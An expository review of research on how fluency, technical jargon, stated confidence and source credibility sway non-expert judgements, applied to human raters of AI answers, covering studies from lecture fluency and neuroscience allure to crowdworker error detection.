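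This time, both groups predicted that they would score 62%. The speaker's voice affected students' opinions of the speaker but not, on average, their estimates of their own learning. In the third experiment, where students took the test a day later, those who said they had based their prediction on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident after the fluent lecture. The slides may have given the other students a better basis for their predictions.

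For *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) filmed two versions of a 31-minute lecture. The speaker moved around and gestured in one, and read from notes in a monotone in the other. Students who saw the livelier version thought they had learned more, but memory tests found no difference between the groups, either immediately or a day later. Students consistently rate a fluent speaker more highly, but they don't always think they have learned more.

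None of these experiments asked whether the students believed the lecture, and the content was the same in each version. The low ratings for the halting speaker may also have been reasonable, since people who stumble through an explanation often know less about the subject, and the students couldn't tell that she was acting. Fluency is weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, which can write smoothly whether its answer is right or wrong. Written answers also have no voice or gestures, so the lecture results apply more directly to an AI system that speaks.

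### Irrelevant neuroscience

Experiments on technical language come closer to what raters do, because participants read short explanations and rate how good they are. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Good and bad explanations each came in two versions, with and without irrelevant neuroscience.

One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which locates the process in the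 brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise the results for three groups:

- **Novices (81 people)** preferred good explanations to bad ones, but rated the bad ones more highly when they contained neuroscience.
- **Students in a cognitive neuroscience class (22 people)** did the same, so taking a course in the subject didn't protect them.
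- **Neuroscience experts (48 people)** gave bad explanations no extra credit for the neuroscience, and found good explanations less satisfying with it than without it.

The bad explanations in this experiment were empty rather than false, so the results don't measure the false positive rate. They show only that irrelevant material can make an explanation more satisfying. On average, even the novices could tell good explanations from bad ones.

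Longer explanations also seem better to people, and adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. In a study of 322 people, they found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. They also had 255 people choose between a good and a bad explanation side by side, as many raters of AI answers do. People generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

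Irrelevant material from other sciences can have a similar effect to irrelevant neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier study covering six fields, from social science to physics. People preferred explanations with irrelevant material from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience appeared in an explanation of psychology. People may generally believe that a good explanation breaks things down into smaller parts, and that belief is often sensible. Critics could argue that the additions improved the explanations in some way, although experts had confirmed that the additions explained nothing.

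#### What the replications found

Väth and colleagues used the "curse of knowledge" item as a classroom exercise for years, collecting ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen. Adding neuroscience lowered these students' ratings of the good explanation more than it raised their ratings of the circular one. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one scored −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it.

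Because this was only one item, Väth and colleagues followed it with a preregistered online study of all 18. In that study, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings. Good explanations scored higher than bad ones at every level of expertise. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (p < .001 for the difference between groups). Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no evidence that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

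In the fitted model, a good explanation had about twice the odds of a circular one of being rated above any given point on the scale. Adding the irrelevant sentence also roughly doubled those odds for someone whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma. This estimated benefit disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience, and for senior neuroscience researchers the sentence lowered the odds by about 40%. These figures assume that the effect changes by equal steps from one level of expertise to the next. They also use the direction given in the paper's text, although a note to the results table labels the neuroscience variable the other way round.

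The average effect across many studies is smaller than this suggests for the least expert readers. In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of *g* = 0.25, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the neuroscience version would be higher than one of the version without neuroscience about 57% of the time. If raters preferred the more technical of two otherwise equal answers at that rate, its Bradley–Terry score would be about 0.28 points higher.

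That average is quite uncertain. Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, so studies with no effect may be missing. The effect also varied so much that they would expect a new study to find anything from −0.22 to 0.72. It was stronger when the same people saw explanations with and without neuroscience, as raters might when comparing two AI answers. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict. So a developer who asks which answer is more satisfying may get more of this bias than one who asks which is correct, though no experiment in the meta-analysis tested that on AI answers.

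There is weaker evidence that brain images make claims more persuasive than that neuroscience language does. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people agreed more with a news article when a brain image accompanied it. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using an article that claimed brain scans could detect lies. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

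Michael and colleagues then repeated the Weisberg experiment five times, using only the bad explanations, to test whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience in general. When they combined their results with the original, neuroscience wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, so scepticism doesn't explain the failure of the images. The images may have failed because the news article already contained neuroscience in words, which left little for a picture to add.

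People's existing beliefs also affect whether they find neuroscience persuasive. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had participants read about an invented study whose result either agreed or conflicted with what they already believed. Participants found the neuroscience persuasive when it agreed with them and criticised the same neuroscience when it didn't. Technical material may therefore influence raters most when they have no prior opinion on a question, which is common when they don't know the subject.

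### An equation that means nothing

The neuroscience in these experiments was irrelevant, but it was about psychology. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, added mathematics that made no sense at all. He recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. They rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

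Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times, presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

| Field of postgraduate degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
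|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The equation's overall advantage of 4.7 points is about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience. Participants who had read over 100 research reports favoured the equation no less than those who had read 10 to 100.

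Eriksson concluded that people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't show the effect. That conclusion is reasonable for the first three fields, but only 16 people had medical degrees, and their ratings are consistent with anything from a penalty of about 5 points to an advantage of about 11. Eriksson also acknowledged that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields.

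The abstract with the equation was also one sentence longer, and no participant saw a version with an extra sentence in plain words. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that length alone makes explanations more satisfying, so some of the 4.7 points may have come from the added sentence rather than the mathematics. Both abstracts came from respected papers, so the result doesn't establish that an equation can make bad research look good.

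### Why easy text and difficult text can both impress people

If people like what they can process easily, a meaningless equation should lower their opinion of an abstract. Oppenheimer (2006) found something closer to that effect in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, which tested whether complicated language makes an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used it for this purpose.

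In his first experiment, he altered extracts from applications to study English literature by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a word processor's thesaurus. Each student read either an original extract, one with a third of the eligible words replaced, or one with all of them replaced. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

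Automatically replacing words with longer ones can produce clumsy sentences, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version, compared with 4.26 for the original. In another experiment, students read one of two published translations of a passage by Descartes. They rated the author as more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether or not they knew who had written the passage. Knowing that it was Descartes raised the rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler language did.

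Oppenheimer's first four experiments give some evidence that needlessly long words make readers think less of a writer, because the results all point the same way. Each experiment alone is weak, though. With conventional two-sided tests, the main comparisons have p-values of about .09, .06, .05 and .10, and a separate test for a steady decline in the first experiment gives .04. These statistics don't support Oppenheimer's description of the effect as "extremely robust".

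Oppenheimer's last experiment suggests how the two sets of findings could fit together. He printed an application essay on a printer that was low on toner, so the text was faint and streaky. Readers of the faint version rated the applicant's intelligence higher (5.0) than readers of the clear version did (4.0). Oppenheimer's explanation is that they could see why the page was hard to read, didn't want to penalise the applicant, and overcorrected. If this is right, the effect of difficulty depends on what readers think caused it. But only 27 students took part, so the reversal needs a larger test.

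Readers can see that an applicant who writes "utilise" for "use" has made a simple subject harder than it needs to be. But readers who can't follow an equation may conclude that the subject is difficult and that the author understands it. The jurors who favoured a distinguished professor when his testimony was complex may have reasoned similarly. Oppenheimer suggests that his results could reverse if people came to associate difficult text with intelligent authors. He also notes that he studied unnecessary long words, and that his readers were Stanford students who could understand them. A technical term may improve a text if it is the most precise one available.

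The experiments also measured different things. Oppenheimer mostly asked participants how intelligent the author was, Eriksson asked about the quality of research, and the neuroscience researchers usually asked how satisfying an explanation was. None of them was asking whether a claim was true, and a reader might think a writer pompous and still believe the claims.

Technical-sounding text doesn't have to be difficult, either. A person can get the gist of the sentence about the frontal lobe without knowing where the frontal lobe is. Bennett and McLaughlin found that neuroscience particularly affects people's sense of their own understanding, so it probably makes an explanation feel more complete rather than impressing people by confusing them. The specialist-sounding answer about the aeroplane wing may have the same appeal. An AI answer can combine readable prose with technical detail, so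 raters may respond to both at once. These experiments varied only one or the other, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### Easy explanations and confidence in one's own judgement

An answer that is easier to understand may be easier for non-experts to judge, but it may also make them think they need less help. In *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues had lay people read real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. According to Alex Fradera's summary in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, the 73 participants were all German and had a range of educational backgrounds.

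After reading the popular articles, readers agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement. They also had less desire to consult someone who knew the subject better, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a simplified account can make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture.

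Some of this is reasonable. People have more grounds for agreeing with an argument they have understood, and readers who can't follow a specialist article ought to feel unsure. Articles for the public also leave out details and qualifications, so they differed from the specialist articles in content as well as in ease of reading. The weaker desire for advice is worrying because readers of an article that omits the complications can't tell what they are missing.

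An answer's clarity could affect whether raters choose to judge it at all. If a dense answer containing an error makes raters realize they lack the expertise to judge it, they may skip it or pass it to a specialist where the rules allow. A clear answer with the same error gives them less reason to do so.

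## Can a non-expert reasonably work out which expert to believe?

Someone who realises they can't understand an answer may look for a person who can, but this only helps if they can tell who that is. Philosophers disagree about whether non-experts can make that choice for good reasons or have to trust someone blindly.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that relying on experts is often rational. A layperson may have no evidence for a claim but good reason to think that an expert has some. Hardwig believed that relativity was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and thought he might never be able to follow the case for it. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. One particle-physics paper he discusses had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on working everything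 out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

This advice works less well when experts disagree. Laypeople can ask other experts who is best, but the best experts may disagree too. Hardwig accepted that a layperson then has no method for choosing and must either suspend belief or decide on "some admittedly nonrational basis". A rater comparing two contradictory answers is in much the same position, but may not be allowed to leave the item blank.

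### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought novices could sometimes work out which expert to believe. He imagined a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that could settle the matter, and no time to train in it. He compared this novice to a juror who didn't see a crime but has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman suggested five kinds of similar evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

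#### Arguments

A novice could accept a conclusion because they know the premises are true and can see that the premises support it. Goldman calls this *direct* justification. Novices rarely have it, because only specialists can assess many of the premises.

Goldman therefore proposes an *indirect* kind of justification. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never rebuts anything. The novice can't judge whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, but thinks they are much weaker evidence because a well-coached witness can give them too. The students who thought a fluent lecturer knew far more than a halting one with the same script were relying on this weaker evidence.

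Novices can rule out someone who doesn't respond to objections, but this test won't expose someone who responds with plausible errors. In an example from *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011), someone claims that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors, and the first person just repeats the claim. Anyone can see that this doesn't answer the point. If the person had instead said that two of the animals were reptiles, it would have looked like a proper reply, and a novice couldn't have told that it was false.

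#### Agreement of other experts

A novice can count how many other experts support each side, but Goldman uses probability theory to show that extra supporters may add nothing. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who accept it. Learning this should multiply the novice's odds on H by

[P(X accepts | H) / P(X accepts | not H)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts and H) / P(Y accepts | X accepts and not H)].

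The left-hand fraction measures the evidence from X, and the right-hand fraction measures what Y adds to it. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand fraction equals one and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose expert X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If claim H starts out as likely to be true as false, X's support raises its probability to 80%. If an equally good expert judges H independently and also supports it, the probability rises to about 94%. Adding any number of disciples who believe whatever X believes would leave it at 80%. But a second expert who hears X's reasons, looks for objections and finds that the objections fail does provide some further evidence.

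Novices seldom know how independent experts are of one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman replied that this is unsafe because people in the same field often take their views from the same third party. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra holds whenever a second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, so what matters in practice is how often that happens.

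Two raters could easily accept an answer only because they both notice its technical vocabulary, in which case the second rating adds no evidence that the answer is right.

#### Credentials

Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement. Examiners award a degree when they are satisfied that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The degree is therefore only as informative as the examiners' knowledge. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health profession for having doubtful expertise despite its many formal qualifications.

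Anderson gives credentials more weight and ranks people by their degrees, research activity and recognition in the field. This would help a novice choose between a climate scientist and someone with no scientific training, but it helps less when both sides have eminent supporters. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigners who spread doubt about established science.

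#### Interests and biases

Novices can often find out who pays an expert, even if they can't follow the expert's work. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives a novice a reason to be more cautious about favourable results that a company paid for. It doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may have chosen to fund research on drugs they already expected to do well.

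This evidence is less useful if both experts have something to gain, or if a whole field has the same bias. Levy notes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of following grant money, just as climate scientists accuse sceptics of serving industry. He thinks the accusation against the scientists is much weaker, but doubts that a novice who trusted neither side could establish this.

#### Track record

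Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can use this evidence even if they couldn't have judged the expert's answers when they were given, because some answers become easy to check later. Most people in 2000 couldn't have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now runs. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines would help a patient. Once novices have identified some experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

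Track records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Track records can also be hard to interpret. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but you don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. For larger questions, such as whether Covid lockdowns did more good than harm, experts may not agree on what counts as a success.

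### How far can novices get?

Goldman concluded that novices often face a daunting task but can sometimes choose for good reasons. Anderson was much more optimistic. She argued that, on climate change, anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily apply her criteria for judging scientific testimony. Johnny Brennan's 2020 reply was more guarded. As Levy describes it, Brennan hoped that novices could choose better if they also examined how they themselves judge experts.

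Levy thinks all these proposals ask too much of novices. To decide whether scientists agree for good reasons, for example, a novice would have to know how far people in that field ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise. He accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but says they use them to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. People who start out trusting the wrong sources will therefore tend to trust other wrong sources too.

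Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, in which each side has practised debaters, credentials and a story about the other side's motives. He suggests that when a track record is easy to understand, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. Many questions that raters see are much less contentious. Experts on flight aren't divided over the longer-path theory of lift, so a rater with a few minutes and a web browser could look it up. A rater who has to judge from the two answers alone has much less evidence.

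### Is it a fallacy to go by the source?

Critical-thinking textbooks have traditionally treated appeals to authority as fallacies, because arguments are supposed to be judged on their content. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a newer approach based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If nurses are right about cough remedies more often than people with no medical training, ignoring who is speaking means losing useful information.

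Collins and colleagues discuss a simple model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Let h be the listener's initial probability that a claim is true, and r the initial probability that the source is reliable. After the source makes the claim, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the claim is true = h(1 + r) / [h(1 + r) + (1 − h)(1 − r)]

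probability that the source is reliable = 2hr / [2hr + (1 − r)].

The table shows the results for a source that the listener initially thinks has a 50% chance of being reliable.

| Probability of the claim before | Probability of the claim after | Probability that the source is reliable after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |

An unlikely claim therefore becomes more believable while its source becomes less so. A rater with no idea whether a claim is true is in the middle row. They should believe the claim more after hearing it, but they have no reason to change their trust in the source. A rater who learned the longer-path theory of lift at school is closer to the bottom row. When an answer repeats the theory, they will become more confident in both the theory and whoever wrote the answer, even though the theory is wrong.

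People seem to reason roughly this way. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 91 people to rate how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10, then to imagine hearing each claim from a particular person and rate it again. For example, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict claimed that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Overall, reliable sources raised ratings by 1.9 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. The drop doesn't fit Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source's word is at worst uninformative. It does fit a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere in which a source can be wrong more often than chance, so that its support for a claim is evidence against it.

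However, the unreliable speakers often lacked both knowledge and a reason to be honest. One was an oven salesperson on commission. So the experiment can't separate distrust of ignorance from distrust of motives. In a second experiment, 131 people rated the speakers instead, and how they changed their ratings depended on whether a claim was expected or unexpected.

Dual-process theories of persuasion predict that people with little at stake will go by the source and largely ignore the argument. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) sets out the Bayesian prediction that people should always use both the source and the argument, because a source's reliability affects how much its claims are worth as evidence. Collins and colleagues (2018) report that participants did use both, even in invented scenarios where they had little at stake. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*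 (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) describes two further experiments in which people rated claims that had an expert's support, and the ratings broadly matched a Bayesian model.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because one mainly describes how people think and the other what the evidence supports. A rater might go by a credential out of laziness and still reach the most reasonable conclusion available, or think hard and misjudge how much weight the credential deserves. Bayes' rule can't prevent the second mistake because, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't specify how reliable a source is to begin with.

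### How much is a cue worth?

Cue validity can be written as a *likelihood ratio*:

P(cue | right answer) / P(cue | wrong answer).

To update on a cue, a rater multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers that show the cue divided by the share of wrong answers that do. Suppose 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones show technical command, which gives a ratio of two. If a rater initially thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, seeing technical command should raise its probability of being right from 50% to about 67%.

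The base rate of correct answers also matters. On hard questions where only 20% of answers are right, the same cue raises the probability that an answer is right to 33%, so it is still probably wrong. A rater can be correct that technical command is a good sign and still be too quick to accept the answer.

Now suppose the rater judges a new source that shows technical command in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio is one, so the cue doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the probability should stay at 50%. A rater who still uses the old ratio will put it at 67%, which is 17 percentage points too high. If the rater accepts every answer with the cue, the false positive rate rises from 40% to 95%.

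The rater can't discover this change by reading more answers, because that requires knowing which answers were right. They will notice only that more answers now sound expert, which looks like an improvement. Training on human ratings could itself cause such a change.

### Confidence, before and after a mistake

People generally find confident witnesses more credible, but this can change when they learn that a witness was wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and colleagues found that participants lost more faith in a witness who had been confident about an error than in one who had been unsure about it. The less confident witness could then even seem more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people pay attention to *calibration*, meaning how well someone's confidence matches how often they are right.

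In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found the same pattern with advisers. Showing confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who proved inaccurate. In a second study, where information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, participants followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. They were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance data when the adviser was more confident. This is worrying for rating AI answers, because confidence made people less likely to check whether it was justified.

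How someone expresses confidence also matters. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney et al., 2019) found that people who had put their overconfidence into words lost their advantage once others saw their actual performance. People who had shown it only through their manner usually kept theirs, unless they had clearly tied it to a claim that could be proved wrong. An AI answer has no posture or facial expression, but it can likewise sound assured without stating how likely it is to be right. Unlike an authoritative tone, a statement such as "I'm 95% certain" gives raters a specific claim to compare with the model's accuracy later. But raters who never learn which answers were right can't use either the statement or the tone to correct their trust.

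### When the source is an AI model

Goldman's five kinds of evidence apply differently when the source is an AI model. The rater may have plenty of argument to read, but a model can usually produce some reply to any objection, so having one is weak evidence of knowledge. The rater can also easily get agreement by asking the same model again or trying another. That agreement may add little, because repeated answers from one model come from the same training, and models that learned from similar text may share misconceptions.

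A model has no career to support any credentials it claims and, unlike an expert witness, no salary or professional reputation to protect. Its developer has a commercial interest in answers that people like, but when a rater compares two answers from the same model, that interest applies equally to both.

Track record is the most promising of the five, and in some ways a model's is easier to test than a person's. Researchers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers and repeat the test whenever the model changes. GPT-6 Astra's score on *TheoPhysEval* is one such record, though these records are only as reliable as the answer key. A good record on calculations also may not predict how well a model gives advice or handles open-ended research questions.

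A rater's own experience of using a model is a poor substitute for such tests, because a non-expert who never finds out that an answer was wrong will remember it as a success. Levy says he can easily tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but a wrong answer can also be fluent and relevant.

Even an excellent track record doesn't help a rater choose between two answers from the same model, since it applies equally to both. The rater needs a record of how well some feature that differs between the answers has predicted which answers are correct. For instance, researchers could measure how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence and when it states 60%. The rater would then know how much to rely on this model's stated confidence, without assuming that it means what it would coming from a person.

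## What sways people who rate AI answers?

Raters rarely have a record of which features go with right answers, so they judge by what they notice. To find out what sways them, some researchers run experiments in which they change a feature, such as tone, and see whether ratings change. This can establish that the feature made the difference. Other researchers analyse votes people have already cast. This covers many more answers, but it can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of whatever usually comes with it. For example, people who vote for longer answers may be impressed by the length or may want the extra information.

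Most of the measurements involve models that developers have since replaced, so the error rates are out of date. Readers' responses to a confident tone or a list of sources probably change more slowly, though this is an assumption.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested tone directly. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They told the models to answer cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. They used other instructions to request simple words suitable for a child, or the long words and technical terms of an expert. Crowdworkers saw only the answers and marked any errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

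| Style requested | Crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, although the researchers found at least as many there as in ordinary answers. For every ten errors the researchers found in each type of answer, crowdworkers flagged about six in cautious answers, two in ordinary answers and one in assertive answers. These figures are ratios of overall rates, so some of the answers crowdworkers flagged may have been right.

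The researchers' own rates are imprecise because they appear to come from only 48 to 60 answers per style. The gap between the cautious answers (6 of 48) and the assertive ones (14 of 57) could be due to chance (p ≈ .12). The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused more requests when they had to be cautious (24% compared with 3.5%), though the table excludes refusals.

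These crowdworkers could have checked the answers, because their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers. Some errors may have got through because checking takes time, not because the crowdworkers lacked the knowledge.

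In this experiment, an expert persona's assertiveness made crowdworkers less likely to notice factual errors, but complex language had no significant effect on how often they flagged them. A separate group rating overall quality gave slightly higher scores to assertive and complex answers than to ordinary ones. Across all answers, those that seemed more assertive or more complex tended to get higher quality scores (correlations of 0.68 and 0.53, respectively). These correlations are harder to interpret, since people may find an answer more assertive because they think it is good.

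Crowdworkers had trouble judging accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt. When other crowdworkers gave each answer a single quality score, refusals lowered the score much more than factual errors did.

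In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report similar confusion among people who evaluated several models over three rounds. The evaluators often mixed up correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written but wrong answers. However, the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms each round, and tiredness may also have contributed, so the study can't establish that density was the cause.

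### When the model says how sure it is

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects.

In the second experiment, with 179 of these people, the explanation stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Each step up in stated confidence made participants more confident that the answer was right. For each step, the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording had an effect than if it had none. Question difficulty can't explain the result, because Steyvers and colleagues paired the same questions with different wordings for different people.

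It is reasonable to believe an expression of uncertainty in a model's answer if the wording reflects the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to that answer. The wording usually didn't reflect this, because the researchers had dictated it. They therefore looked separately at the ratings where the wording and the internal confidence happened to match. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

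They didn't get more multiple-choice questions right, though. Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on when they doubted the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they overrode its answer in 18% of cases. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model's original answers were right in 39%. A rater only has to decide whether to accept an answer, so a well-founded warning may help a rater more than it helped these participants.

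### Longer and more polished explanations

The same experiment varied how much the model wrote. Some participants saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or just the answer and the model's confidence. People trusted answers with a short explanation more than answers with none, and trusted answers with a long explanation most.

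Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the model but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the *AUC*, the probability that a participant rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data moderately favoured no real difference between the two.

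When participants in the first experiment saw ordinary explanations, written without any instruction about length or confidence, they scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations therefore left out much of what the models could have conveyed about their reliability.

Raters may also penalise an answer more for being short than for being wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A reader can notice bad grammar without checking anything, but has to know the facts or look them up to spot a factual error. How bad this is depends on the errors, because a useful answer with one wrong date may deserve a better rating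 than one too short to be useful. Wu and Aji also had raters score several qualities separately, which improved the ratings given by language models but did not significantly improve those given by crowdworkers.

Programmers have missed errors in polished answers even when they could run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. They found mistakes in 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers. They then gave 12 programmers 20 minutes each to judge pairs of answers, one from each source, in the same format. The programmers could search the web and test the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

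Participants failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 said its logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. But participants who were more familiar with a topic weren't significantly better at spotting wrong answers about it.

The programmers still preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, concise and useful, so polish didn't outweigh everything else. The study can't establish how much polish mattered, because Kabir and colleagues didn't vary it and people don't always know why they believed something. The sample was also small, with 56 pairs of ratings. The reported 39.34% may be an average of the participants' individual rates, because no whole number of judgements out of 56 or fewer gives that percentage.

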